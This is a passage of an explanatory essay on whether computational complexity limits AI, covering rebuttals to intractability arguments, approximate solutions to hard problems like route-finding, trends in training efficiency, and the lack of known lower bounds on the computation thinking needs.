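A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behavior includes every kind of pattern, however hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper and the examples include what they write on it, learning may become easier. If the examples leave out something essential, such as the secret key a person uses to encode messages, no system could learn to predict the result, but this would hardly show that the system had failed to learn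 to think.

Children are also evidence against the claim, because they learn human behavior from examples within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues could rightly answer that children start with brains shaped by evolution. In that case, learning is tractable with the right starting design, and the difficulty lies in finding that design. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like cognition is tractable. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

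Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks no physical process could tractably produce creatures that use language. The Earth is a physical system, and it has produced such creatures. So either the supposedly hard problems have quick solutions, which few theorists believe, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first option easier to accept.

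The dilemma is less useful against van Rooij and colleagues, because their proof is about learning from examples of human behavior, and evolution didn't produce us that way. A third possibility is that the problem had only one size on Earth, and may have been manageable at that size even if it is intractable in general. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether four billion years was a long or a short time for solving it.

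### Hard problems that people solve every day

A broader argument holds that intelligence must run into exponential difficulty, because planning and reasoning include problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to a version by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI.

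Gwern mainly objects that results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which an intelligent agent rarely needs. Deutsch's example of a hard problem was finding the shortest route between a large set of cities, yet people have solved it for 85,900 cities. By 2007, they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take far more computation than getting that close, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it.

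People can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot that can't see well enough to find its way can follow barcodes on the floor. And even when two agents face the same exponential growth, one may have much better hardware or code.

These examples support the view that the minimum hardware for a mind is low, since good approximations take much less computation than perfect answers. They are less conclusive about how hard the mind's design would be to find, because engineers without a good model of how minds work would, like natural selection, need partial successes to guide them. Not every problem offers partial successes, since a nearly correct cipher key is worthless even though a nearly shortest route is useful.

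Evolution's success suggests that at least one path to a mind includes many useful intermediate steps. The gradual improvement of AI systems is similar evidence. Neither rules out a more efficient design that no such path leads to.

### Measuring progress without knowing the distance

When Ngo put his question to Yudkowsky, he cited an OpenAI estimate of how fast training methods had improved. By 2019, training a network to recognize photographs as well as a leading system from 2012 took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. The amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

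Progress with language models seems to have been faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

These figures are for training, whereas the hardware floor is for running a mind. They may not apply to small machines either. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the gain came from changes that save more computation in larger models, so a method that greatly improves a model in a data center may do little for one on a home computer.

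Even a perfect measure of progress so far wouldn't show how much remains, because the record would look the same whether the minimum was near or far. Suppose a certain level of thought now takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the requirement halves every eight months. If the minimum is 10¹³, progress will stop in a little over two years. If it is a million, about what a 286 processor could manage, progress could continue for nearly 18 years.

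To know the distance, we would also need a lower bound, such as the one theorists have for sorting. Any method that sorts a billion names by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 28.5 billion comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 28.9 billion, so no future method of this kind can reduce the worst case by more than 2%. For thinking, nobody has proved a useful lower bound higher than the few steps it takes to read a question and write an answer.
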